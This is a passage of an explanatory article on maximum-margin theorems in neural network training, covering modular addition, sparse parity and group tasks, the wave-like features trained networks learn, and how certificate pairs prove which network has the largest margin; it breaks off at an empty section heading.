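# Maximum-margin theorems and the features neural networks learn on modular addition, parity and group tasks

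## What are the tasks, the networks and the margin?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has many adjustable weights, and usually many different settings of those weights classify every training example correctly. Researchers who study *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training method to lead to some of these solutions rather than others, try to work out which one training will reach. Much of their work concerns the margin, which is roughly the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. They have proved several theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a network trained long enough tends towards the largest margin it can reach with weights of a given size.

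It is often hard to tell from such general results what a network will learn from a particular task. A few algebraic tasks are an exception. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out the largest-margin networks for these tasks exactly. The weights are waves, or the counterparts of waves in more complicated algebra, and other researchers had already found similar weights in trained networks.

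### The three tasks

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For a whole number p, the residues modulo p are the numbers 0, 1, …, p−1, and (a+b) mod p is the remainder when a+b is divided by p. For example, 5+4 = 9, so (5+4) mod 7 = 2. The network receives a pair of residues (a,b) and must pick (a+b) mod p from the p possible classes. The dataset of all p² pairs (49 for p=7) is called the *full table*.

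In the (n,k)-sparse parity task, the input is a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Only k of the bits matter, and the label is their product. For example, if n=4, k=2 and the relevant bits are the first and third, the input (−1, +1, +1, −1) has the label (−1)·(+1) = −1. Flipping either relevant bit reverses the label. The task is hard because the network has to find the relevant bits, and one relevant bit alone does not help predict the label. Among the inputs whose first bit is −1, half have the label +1 and half have −1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses the task as a test bed for this reason. With a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of k.

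The third task is composition in a finite group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the six permutations of three objects form a group, which gives 36 pairs to learn. Five objects have 120 permutations and 14,400 pairs. The order of composition can matter. Let a swap the objects in the first two places and b swap those in the last two, and let ab mean "first b, then a". Starting from ABC, ab gives ACB and then CAB, while ba gives BAC and then BCA. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to output ab from the pair (a,b) for several groups. Modular addition is a special case, because the residues modulo p form a group under addition, the cyclic group of p elements.

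### The network

Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the constants that many networks add to a neuron's input. Each input is *one-hot*: the residue a enters as a list of p numbers with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a weight list by a one-hot input simply picks out one entry, so a hidden neuron amounts to three lists of p numbers, u, v and w. On the pair (a,b) it contributes

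(u_a + v_b)² w

to the output. The neuron looks up u_a and v_b, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by the list w, so that the score of class c rises by (u_a + v_b)² w_c. The full network adds up the contributions of its m neurons and predicts the class with the highest score. For p=7 each neuron has 21 weights.

The squaring step is the network's *activation function*. The square expands to u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b², where only the middle term depends on both inputs. Without the square, each class's score would be a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b. Such scores cannot get the whole table right, because the scores of the correct answers would have the same total over the table as the scores of the answers one step too high.

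Practical networks more often use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The square makes exact algebra possible, which is why Gromov (2023) analysed the same quadratic network in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. For a general group, the lists u, v and w have one entry per group element. For parity, a neuron has one input list u with n entries and an output list w with two entries, one per label. It computes (u·x)^k w, where u·x is the sum of the input bits weighted by u.

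### Cross-entropy, weight decay and homogeneity

Training lowers the average *cross-entropy* loss over the examples. Cross-entropy first converts the scores into probabilities, giving a class c with score s_c the probability exp(s_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose three classes have scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If all the scores double, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, although the prediction does not change. A network that already classifies every example correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores.

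*Weight decay* works against this growth. In its textbook form it adds a penalty, so that training lowers

average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r

where θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖ for a measure of their size (a norm), λ for the strength of the penalty and r for a positive power. With plain gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers this total, there is nothing more to say. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales each weight's step according to the gradients that weight has recently received, and then it matters where the decay enters. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, point out that a penalty added before the rescaling presses harder on weights with small gradients than a separate shrinking step does. The variant with the separate step is AdamW.

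A network is *homogeneous* of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^ν. The quadratic network has degree 3, because (cu_a + cv_b)² · cw equals c³ (u_a + v_b)² w. Replacing the square with ReLU in this bias-free network gives degree 2. The parity network has degree k+1. Lyu and Li (2019) call ν the "order" in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

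### The margin and the norm

The margin on one example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. It is positive exactly when the network classifies the example correctly. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples.

Addition modulo 2 is small enough to do by hand. The table has four pairs and the answer is 0 when a=b and 1 otherwise. Two neurons suffice:

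- The "equal" neuron has u = (1, −1), v = (1, −1) and w = (1, −1). Its squared sum is 4 when a=b and 0 otherwise.
- The "unequal" neuron has u = (1, −1), v = (−1, 1) and w = (−1, 1). Its squared sum is 4 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise.

On the pair (0,0), only the equal neuron activates, giving class 0 a score of 4 and class 1 a score of −4. Class 0 is correct, so the margin is 4 − (−4) = 8. The other three pairs also have a margin of 8, so the dataset's margin is 8.

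A margin of 8 means little by itself, because doubling every weight multiplies it by 2³, to 64, without changing any prediction. The *normalized margin* is the margin after the weights are rescaled to norm one, so it doesn't depend on their original scale. For a network of degree ν, it equals the original margin divided by the original norm to the power ν. A *max-margin solution* is a set of weights with the largest possible normalized margin. Which weights achieve this can depend on the norm used.

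Morwani and colleagues use a family of norms written La,b, where a and b are exponents unrelated to the inputs. A neuron's size is the a-th root of the sum of the absolute values of its weights, each raised to the power a. The norm combines these sizes in the same way, with b in place of a. L2,2 is the Euclidean length of the whole weight vector, usually called the L2 norm. For the quadratic network they use the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the hidden neurons' weight vectors.

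In the example, each neuron has six weights of size 1, so its length is √6, and the cube of that is about 14.7. The two cubes add up to 29.4, and the L2,3 norm is the cube root of that, about 3.09. Since the degree is 3, the normalized margin is 8/29.4, or 0.27. If we halve the output list of the unequal neuron, the pairs with a=b keep their margin of 8, but the other two drop to 4, so the dataset margin is 4. The cubes then add up to only 24.2, but the normalized margin still falls to 0.165, because the equal neuron's extra margin on the pairs with a=b doesn't raise the dataset margin.

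The exponent 3 matches the degree of the network, which is why Edelman and colleagues describe L2,3 as the natural norm for quadratic activations. A neuron's effect on the scores and its contribution to the cubed norm both grow with the cube of its length, so replacing one neuron with several smaller copies that have the same total effect leaves the norm unchanged. Under the ordinary L2 norm, replacing it with two such copies of equal size raises the sum of squared weights for that neuron by about 26%.

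### Waves on the residues

The weight lists u, v and w can be read in another way, as mixtures of waves. The *discrete Fourier transform* of a list u assigns to each j from 0 to p−1 the number

û(j) = Σ_a u_a exp(−2πi·ja/p)

where the sum runs over all residues a. In real terms, when p is odd, every list of p numbers is a constant plus (p−1)/2 waves of the form α_k cos(2πka/p + φ_k), and the transform recovers the strength α_k and the phase φ_k of each. The whole number k is the *frequency*. The frequencies k and p−k count as one, since cos(2πka/p) and cos(2π(p−k)a/p) agree at every whole number a. Modulo 7 there are three frequencies, and modulo 113 there are 56. A list that is a pure cosine has all its strength at one frequency, whereas a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has the same strength at every frequency apart from the constant.

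What makes waves useful for addition is an identity. For a prime p and any k from 1 to p−1, the residue c that maximises

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

is (a+b) mod p. The cosine reaches 1 only if k(a+b−c) is a multiple of p, and since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a+b−c. On a twelve-hour clock the argument fails for some frequencies: with k=2, the right hour ties with the hour opposite.

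For 5+4 modulo 7 and k=1, the right answer c=2 has the value 1, and the next highest value is 0.62, at c=1 and c=3. With k=2, the next highest value is also 0.62, but at c=5 and c=6. Adding the frequencies widens the gap because each one gives its next highest value to different wrong answers. The sum over all three frequencies is 3 at the right answer and −0.5 at every wrong one, a gap of 3.5, compared with 0.38 for a single frequency. The gap for a single frequency is much smaller when p is larger. Modulo 113 it is only 0.0015, though a single frequency can still give the right answer every time.

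A squaring neuron can produce this cosine. In a *single-frequency neuron*, u, v and w are all waves of the same frequency k, with phases φ_u, φ_v and φ_w. The product formulas for cosines split the mixed term 2u_a v_b w_c into four waves of equal strength. If φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, one of the four is exactly ½ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The other three, and the waves that come from u_a² and v_b², still depend on the neuron's phases. Gromov used this to write down explicit weights that solve the task. The weights give many neurons phases spread around the circle, so that the unwanted waves nearly cancel while the wanted ones add up. The cancellation improves as the network gets wider.

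### What trained networks turned out to contain

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that training produces something very like this construction. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113, using AdamW and 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network fitted its training pairs early but became accurate on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

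The trained network relied almost entirely on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over these five accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70%. This is good evidence that the network depends on these waves. Four more runs from other random starting weights used different sets of three or four frequencies. When networks were trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random, instead of weight decay, their input and output weights were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

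The finding has held up well beyond that one transformer. Chughtai and colleagues saw the same thing on permutations, where the networks used irreducible representations, the matrix counterparts of frequencies, instead of waves. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a few dominant frequencies in both transformers and plain feed-forward networks, whatever the activation function. Sager and colleagues varied the training algorithm, and every version that generalised after a delay on modular addition learned the same wave-based computation, though the number of neurons involved differed a good deal.

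The number of frequencies depends on the architecture. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on the full addition table modulo 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, this full coverage is typical of networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. Adding depth, or letting the network learn its own encoding of the inputs, reduces the number of frequencies to one that grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The network that Morwani and colleagues analyse has one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, so it is only loosely comparable to Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

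This does not explain why the waves appear, since there are other ways to add hours on a clock. Edelman and colleagues note that one can count up one hour at a time, add and then subtract twelve, or remember the answer. The architecture does not force the choice either, because the quadratic network can also store the table pair by pair, with weights that favour no frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still treats the question as open, because a network that can represent addition with waves will not necessarily learn to do so. Morwani and colleagues asked why training should lead to these features when other weights fit the data just as well. Their answer is that training favours a large normalized margin, and that the pair-by-pair solution has a smaller margin than the waves.

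## Does training lead to the maximum margin?

The claim that training favours a large normalized margin comes from a series of theorems that began with models much simpler than neural networks. Some concern the lowest point of a loss with weight decay, and others the path training takes without weight decay. Only the theorems about the lowest point guarantee the largest margin for networks in general.

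### Linear models

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. The classifier has one list of weights w, and its prediction is the sign of the score w·x. The margin on an example is the label times the score, which agrees with the earlier definition if the two classes have the scores ½w·x and −½w·x.

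The theorem's main assumptions are that some choice of w classifies every training example correctly, that the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows (as cross-entropy does), and that gradient descent takes small enough steps. The weights then grow without limit, and their direction converges to the one with the largest margin for a given L2 norm. This happens from any starting point and without weight decay.

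Two data points are enough to see why. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2), both with the label +1, so that the margins are w₁ on A and 2w₂ on B. The shortest w that gives both points a margin of at least 1 is (1, ½), so in the max-margin direction w₁ is twice w₂. Take the loss exp(−w₁) + exp(−2w₂), and let the steps of gradient descent shrink towards zero, which turns training into a smooth path called *gradient flow*. The weights then obey

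dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2 exp(−2w₂)

and if they start at zero, the solution is w₁ = log(1+t) and w₂ = ½ log(1+4t).

At first w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁, because B is the longer vector. By t = 1 the margin is 1.61 on B and 0.69 on A, so the factor exp(−margin) weakens B's effect on the gradient more than A's. As a result, w₁ overtakes w₂ at t = 2. The ratio w₁/w₂ reaches 1.67 at t = 1,000 and slowly approaches 2.

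The result depends on the exponential in the loss. If two points have margins of 5 and 10, the factor exp(−margin) is about 148 times larger for the point with the smaller margin. Doubling the weights raises the margins to 10 and 20, and the ratio to about 22,000. As the weights grow, only the points with the smallest margin continue to affect the direction. If the loss were 1/margin instead, the corresponding factor would be 1/margin², and the ratio would stay at 4 however large the weights became. On A and B, gradient flow with that loss leads to w₁/w₂ = 1.26 and a normalized margin of 0.78, below the maximum of 0.89.

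The proof follows the same reasoning. In the limit, the gradient and the direction of w are both combinations, with positive coefficients, of the examples with the smallest margin. In the example, (1, ½) is 1·A + ¼·B, and the factors exp(−margin) for A and B approach the same 4-to-1 ratio. For a linear model, any w of this form is the max-margin solution, because minimising the length of w under linear constraints is a convex problem, so any point that meets the first-order conditions is a global optimum. Soudry and colleagues extended the result to cross-entropy with several classes, for almost all separable datasets. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Adam converged to a different direction in one of their tests.

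### The lowest point of the regularised loss

The margins of a neural network are not linear in its weights, so the convexity argument fails. One alternative is to ignore how training proceeds and study only the global minimisers of the loss. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) does this for the cross-entropy loss with weight decay of strength λ. Its theorem covers any homogeneous network whose output varies continuously with its weights, and allows the penalty to be any norm raised to any positive power r. If the network can classify all the training examples correctly, the normalized margin of the global minimiser tends to the maximum as λ goes to zero.

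The proof compares two networks of the same size. Let R be the norm of the minimiser and γ its normalized margin, and scale a max-margin solution, with normalized margin γ*, up to the norm R as well. Both networks now pay the same penalty, so the minimiser's cross-entropy cannot be the higher of the two. With n examples, K classes and a network of degree ν, the minimiser's cross-entropy is at least

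(1/n) log(1 + exp(−R^ν γ))

because at least one example has the margin R^ν γ. The cross-entropy of the scaled max-margin solution is at most

log(1 + (K−1) exp(−R^ν γ*))

because every example has a margin of at least R^ν γ*, and so does every wrong class. When R is large, these bounds together imply that γ falls short of γ* by at most about log(n(K−1))/R^ν. For the full addition table modulo 113 and a network of degree 3, this is about 14.2/R³.

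It remains to show that R grows without limit as λ shrinks. If the weights stayed bounded, the cross-entropy would stay above some positive number. But when λ is tiny, a scaled-up max-margin solution has a total loss close to zero, so bounded weights cannot minimize it.

The margin is measured in the same norm as the penalty, so a penalty on the L2,3 norm leads to the largest L2,3 margin. Morwani and colleagues rely on this theorem when they treat max-margin solutions as a stand-in for trained networks.

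The argument does not involve any training method, and the guarantee is much weaker for a network that only comes close to the minimum loss. Wei and colleagues showed that, for a suitably small λ, a network whose loss is within a factor α of the minimum (with α at most 2) has a normalized margin of at least γ*/(10α^(ν/r)). For the quadratic network with r = 3 and a loss twice the minimum, this guarantees at least a twentieth of the largest margin. Exact descriptions of the max-margin weights apply only at the maximum, so this guarantee does not determine the features.

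### The path of training without a penalty

Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* analyzes the training trajectory of a homogeneous network under gradient flow, with no penalty and a loss with an exponential tail. It assumes that the loss at some point falls below a threshold that guarantees the network classifies every training example correctly. For the loss Σ exp(−q_n), where q_n is the margin on example n, the threshold is 1, since each term must then be below 1 and each margin above zero. The theorem covers only training after that point. It also holds for ordinary gradient descent with small steps if the network is a smooth function of its weights, and Lyu and Li give the quadratic activation as an example that qualifies.

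From then on the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. The normalized margin can dip for short periods, but a smoothed version of it never falls:

log(1/L) / ‖θ‖^ν

where L is the loss. This quantity is at most the normalized margin and at least the normalized margin minus log(n)/‖θ‖^ν, so the difference vanishes as the weights grow.

The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Whenever the weights turn, the smoothed margin rises by an amount that depends on the square of the turning rate. The smoothed margin cannot rise without limit, because the largest normalized margin is finite, so there must be later and later moments when the weights hardly turn. At those moments the gradient points almost exactly along the weights, which is nearly a condition for the largest margin.

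To state the condition exactly, it helps to rewrite the problem. Maximising the L2-normalized margin is the same as minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every example. The weights θ are a *KKT point* (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem if there are multipliers α_n ≥ 0, one for each example, such that

- q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every n
- θ = Σ α_n ∇q_n(θ), where ∇q_n lists how fast the margin on example n changes with each weight
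- α_n = 0 whenever q_n(θ) > 1

With more than two classes, each example has one constraint for every wrong class. Training follows the negative gradient of the loss, which is Σ exp(−q_n) ∇q_n. If this vector points along θ, then θ has the form in the middle condition, with multipliers proportional to exp(−q_n). As the weights grow, the multipliers become negligible for every example whose margin stays above the smallest margin by at least a fixed proportion.

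Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point. They did not prove that the direction converges, and they gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does converge for networks built from a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes polynomials, ReLU and the exponential but excludes functions that oscillate endlessly. They bounded the distance the direction can still travel by a function of how far the smoothed margin is below its limit, so the direction's path has finite length and must converge to a single limit. If the gradients also vary smoothly enough, the angle between the weights and the negative gradient goes to zero. Their proofs cover binary classification, but they expect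 the same tools to work for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

### Why a KKT point may fall short

Being a KKT point is like having zero slope, in that every optimum satisfies the condition, but so can a point with better points nearby. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives simple cases where gradient flow ends at such a point.

One of their examples has a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two data points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. One neuron starts active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the other is inactive on both. The inactive neuron has no gradient, so it never changes, while the active neuron grows and turns until it points straight up, halfway between the data points. After rescaling to a margin of 1, the active neuron's input weights are (0, 2) and its output weight is 2, so the squared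 norm is 8. If each neuron handled one data point instead, the network could reach the same margin with a squared norm of 3.88.

The endpoint is not even a local optimum. Moving the active neuron's horizontal weight from 0 to a small ε tilts it towards the right-hand point. Its vertical weight can then shrink, which reduces the squared norm by about 16ε. The left-hand point loses some margin, but the silent neuron can restore it by adding about 8ε to the squared norm. Gradient flow doesn't find this improvement because the silent neuron has to change first.

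Standard random starting weights lead to this outcome with a fixed positive probability, and it still occurs if the data changes slightly. Vardi and colleagues also point out that moving the two data points closer to pointing in opposite directions can make the final norm arbitrarily many times larger than the optimal norm.

Another of their examples has no ReLU. A network with the score a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ is trained on one data point, (1, 2), with the label +1, starting from a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂, and the gradient for b₂ is proportional to a₂, so both stay at zero and the network uses only x₁. Reaching a margin of 1 this way takes a squared norm of 2, while using only x₂ would take 1.

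In some architectures, the KKT point that training reaches is guaranteed to be an optimum. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. The same holds for two-layer linear networks without shared weights if no hidden neuron ends up with all its input weights at zero. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, they proved only that it reaches a local optimum, and only if no hidden neuron ends up with an input of exactly zero on any training example. None of these results covers networks with quadratic activations.

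However, it is easy to construct a poor KKT point for the quadratic network from the two-neuron solution for addition modulo 2. If we replace the "equal" and "unequal" neurons with two identical copies each, and divide each copy's weights by the cube root of 2, the scores do not change, and all four pairs still have the same margin. For each of the four neurons, the gradient of the summed margins is the same positive multiple of that neuron's weights, so the network is a KKT point after rescaling to a margin of 1. But its L2-normalized margin is only 0.136, compared with 0.192 for the original network. With 100 copies of each neuron, the normalized margin would be a tenth of the original.

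Gradient flow that starts at the copied network only scales up the weights, so the normalized margin never improves. This particular direction is unstable, though. If one copy starts slightly larger than the other, it grows faster, and the smaller copy stops growing at a finite size and becomes negligible, so a random start would be very unlikely to end there. The example also depends on the norm, since the copies do not lower the normalized margin under L2,3.

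### Infinitely wide networks

A silent or missing neuron is less of a problem when there are neurons of every kind. Chizat and Bach (2020) made this precise in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* for networks with infinitely many hidden neurons, each of degree 2, such as a neuron that squares the output of a ReLU and multiplies the result by a fixed sign.

Chizat and Bach describe a network by how much squared weight it has in each direction a neuron can point. The scores are linear in these amounts, and the squared norm is their total. Maximising the margin is therefore a convex problem, as it was for linear models, with one feature for every possible direction. Training could still leave out a useful direction, so they assume that the starting neurons cover every direction. In a network of degree 2, a neuron grows at a rate proportional to its size, so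 its percentage growth depends only on its direction. If some neglected direction offered more margin for the same squared weight, the neurons there would grow exponentially relative to the rest. The limit of training must therefore be a global maximum of the margin.

The theorem is for two classes and requires differentiable neurons, which excludes plain ReLU. It also assumes that the direction of training and the relative influence of the examples converge, and Chizat and Bach left open whether they do. Wei and colleagues obtained a similar result for infinitely wide networks of degree 2 with a penalty. They modified gradient descent to keep re-initialising a tiny fraction of the neurons, and proved that it comes close to the minimum loss in a polynomial number of steps.

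Carrying this over to finite networks takes a very large number of neurons. Ji and Telgarsky proved that a finite network of squared-ReLU neurons comes within 4ε of the infinite-width maximum if, at some time during training, every direction has neurons of both signs within a distance ε and every neuron is within ε of its own final direction. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that covering every direction takes a number of neurons exponential in the number of inputs. Addition modulo 113 has 226 inputs.

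Lyu, Wang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, converges to the largest possible margin, whatever its width. The proof assumes that the weights start small and that the data is linearly separable and symmetric, so that whenever x is in the dataset, −x is too, with the opposite label. They also showed that adding just three suitable points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the maximum.

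Squaring neurons with trainable output weights have degree 3, so the infinite-width argument does not apply to them. Chizat and Bach note that the argument relies on the optimality conditions matching the training dynamics, which happens only in degree 2. In degree 3, a neuron's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, so its percentage growth depends on its size as well as its direction. A large neuron in a mediocre direction can therefore outgrow a small one in a better direction.

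### The gap for the quadratic network

Morwani and colleagues describe the weights that achieve the largest L2,3 margin. Wei and colleagues prove that the global minimisers of the loss with an L2,3 penalty approach that margin as the penalty goes to zero. Concluding that a trained network contains these features also requires assuming that training finds a global minimiser, or something very close to one.

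The theorems about the path of training do not show that training reaches the maximum margin. They apply to the quadratic network, but they show only that training leads to a KKT point, and for the L2 norm instead of L2,3. Weight decay does not solve this, because gradient descent with a small L2 penalty can stop wherever the gradients of the penalty and the cross-entropy balance. There the weights are again a positive combination of the gradients of the margins, as they are at a KKT point, but the combination is not guaranteed to be the best one.

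None of these theorems shows that gradient descent on a finite quadratic network finds a global optimum for either norm. The tasks may be symmetric enough that gradient descent finds one anyway, but showing this requires a separate proof or measurements of the margins that trained networks reach.

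## How can one prove which network has the largest margin? The case of sparse parity

To judge how close training comes to the maximum margin on a task, one first has to know that maximum. Computing one network's margin is easy, but it is much harder to prove that no other setting of the weights does better, because the problem is not convex and there are infinitely many settings to rule out. Morwani and colleagues found a method that can prove this for tasks with a lot of symmetry. Sparse parity is the simplest of their three cases because it has only two classes.

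### From the worst example to an average

The dataset margin is awkward to work with because it depends on whichever example has the smallest margin, and that can change whenever the weights change. An average is easier to handle. Give each example x a weight q(x), where these weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and use them to average a network's margins. The average is never below the smallest margin, and it equals the smallest margin if all the weight is on examples that have it. The largest possible margin is therefore

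γ* = max_θ min_q Σ_x q(x) g(θ, x)

where g(θ, x) is the margin of the network θ on the example x, and θ ranges over all networks with norm at most 1.

A *certificate pair* is a network θ* and a weighting q* that meet two conditions:

- q* puts weight only on examples where θ* has its smallest margin.
- Under q*, no network with norm at most 1 has a larger average margin than θ*.

If such a pair exists, θ* is a max-margin solution. The smallest margin of any other network with norm at most 1 is at most its average margin under q*. That average is at most the average margin of θ* under q*, which equals the smallest margin of θ*. So the other network's dataset margin cannot be larger than that of θ*.

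Some problems have no certificate pair, and the method gives no procedure for finding one. For parity, the natural guess for q* is the uniform weighting over all 2^n inputs, because flipping bits turns any input into any other, so no input is special. A network can compensate for the flip of one bit by changing the sign of the weights on that bit and, if the bit is relevant, swapping its two outputs. Neither change affects the norm.

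### One neuron at a time

The average is also useful because it splits into separate contributions from the neurons. With two classes, the margin is the difference between two scores, and each score is a sum over neurons. The average margin of the network is therefore the sum of the average margins of its neurons. (With more than two classes, the highest wrong score spoils this, and Morwani and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the wrong scores.)

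Let M be the largest average margin that a single neuron of length 1 can have. In a network of degree ν, a neuron of length s can contribute at most s^ν M, so a network whose neurons have lengths s₁, …, s_m has an average margin of at most

M (s₁^ν + … + s_m^ν)

If the norm is L2,ν, the sum in brackets is at most 1 for every network with norm at most 1, so the best possible average is M. A network reaches this average exactly when its norm is 1 and every neuron with non-zero weights is a scaled copy of a best single neuron. The number of such neurons and the way the total size is split among them don't matter.

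This freedom requires the second exponent of the norm to equal the degree. Under the ordinary L2 norm, splitting a neuron into smaller copies wastes weight, as with the copied neurons for addition modulo 2, so the sum in brackets is largest when one neuron has all the weight. If the exponent were larger than the degree, the sum would be largest when all the neurons had the same size. Morwani and colleagues chose the L2,ν norm because they needed to adjust the sizes freely to put every example on the margin.

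### The best neuron for parity

A neuron in the parity network adds (u·x)^k w to the scores. If y is the label of x, the neuron's contribution to the margin on x is

y (u·x)^k (w·b)

where b = (1, −1), so w·b is the output weight for the label +1 minus the output weight for −1.

For k=2 and n=3, with the first two bits relevant, the square expands to

u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + 2u₁u₂x₁x₂ + 2u₁u₃x₁x₃ + 2u₂u₃x₂x₃

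because the square of any bit is 1. Now multiply this by y = x₁x₂ and average over all eight inputs. Any term that still contains a bit averages to zero, because the bit is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Only the term with x₁x₂ loses all its bits, and it leaves 2u₁u₂.

The same happens for any k. A term survives only if it contains every relevant bit an odd number of times and every irrelevant bit an even number of times. Since each term has only k factors, it must contain each relevant bit once and nothing else. There are k! orders in which this can happen, so the neuron's average margin is

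k! · (product of the relevant weights) · (w·b)

The weights on irrelevant bits do not appear in the average, so any length a neuron has there is wasted. For k=2, a neuron with a quarter of its squared length on irrelevant bits can reach at most 65% of the best average.

The output list should be a multiple of b, which makes w·b equal to √2 times the length of w, up to sign. It remains to maximise the product of the k relevant weights and the length of w, while their squares add up to at most 1. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means settles this: if some non-negative numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal. There are k+1 squares, so each must be 1/(k+1). The best average margin is therefore

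γ* = k! · √(2(k+1)^−(k+1))

which is about 0.544 for k=2 and 0.607 for k=4. So far this is only an upper limit on the dataset margin. To show that a network can reach it, one has to combine best neurons so that every input has the same margin.

### Putting every input on the margin

For k=2, one of the best neurons has the weight 1/√3 on each relevant bit and the output list (1, −1)/√6. It squares the sum x₁+x₂, which is ±2 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. Its margin is 1.089 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average margin is 0.544 but its dataset margin is 0.

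Another best neuron squares the difference x₁−x₂ and has the opposite output list. It has a positive margin on exactly the inputs where the sum neuron has none. Together they use the identity

(x₁+x₂)² − (x₁−x₂)² = 4x₁x₂

in which the unwanted squares cancel and only the parity remains. These are the "equal" and "unequal" neurons from the example of addition modulo 2, rewritten for inputs of ±1.

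The network has degree 3, so multiplying all of a neuron's weights by 0.794, the cube root of ½, halves its contribution. If both neurons shrink by this factor, the L2,3 norm of the pair is 1.

| Relevant bits | Label | Margin of the sum neuron | Margin of the difference neuron | Margin of the pair, each halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +1 | 1.089 | 0 | 0.544 |
| Different | −1 | 0 | 1.089 | 0.544 |

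Every input now has a margin of 0.544, so the uniform weighting puts weight only on examples with the smallest margin. No network of norm 1 has a larger average margin under this weighting, which proves that 0.544 is the largest margin possible at that norm. A 70–30 split instead of an equal one would give margins of 0.762 and 0.327. The average would still be 0.544, but the dataset margin would fall to 0.327.

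For larger k, the construction uses one neuron for each pattern of plus and minus signs on the relevant bits. Flipping every sign in a pattern gives the same neuron function, so the two patterns count as one and there are 2^(k−1) neurons, or eight for k=4. Four of the eight have an even number of minus signs and raise the score of the label +1, while the other four raise the score of −1. When the neurons' outputs are added, any term that lacks one of the relevant bits cancels between patterns that differ only in the sign of that bit, leaving a multiple of the product of all k relevant bits.

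### What every optimum has in common

The certificate also restricts every other max-margin network. Such a network has a smallest margin of γ*, so its average margin under the uniform weighting is at least γ*. No average can exceed γ*, so this one is exactly γ*. Because the average is the largest possible, all of the network's neurons must be scaled copies of best neurons. Because the average also equals the smallest margin, every input must have a margin of exactly γ*.

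For parity, this gives a theorem about any network with at least 2^(k−1) neurons that reaches the largest L2,k+1 margin. Each neuron with non-zero weights has these properties:

- It has no weight on irrelevant bits.
- Its weights on the relevant bits all have the same magnitude, which equals the length of its output list, and the output list is a multiple of (1, −1).
- The product of its relevant weights has the same sign as w·b.

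A network that Morwani and colleagues trained on ten bits with k=4 approached the predicted margin and showed these properties.

The equal margins also determine how the neurons share the total size. On inputs of ±1, the k-th powers can produce 2^(k−1) different products of relevant bits (for k=4, a constant, six products of two bits and one product of four). All but the product of all k bits must cancel. These conditions give 2^(k−1) linear equations for the shares of the 2^(k−1) sign patterns, and the only solution gives each pattern an equal share. So every sign pattern must be present, and a network with fewer than 2^(k−1) neurons cannot reach γ*.

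### What the activation builds in

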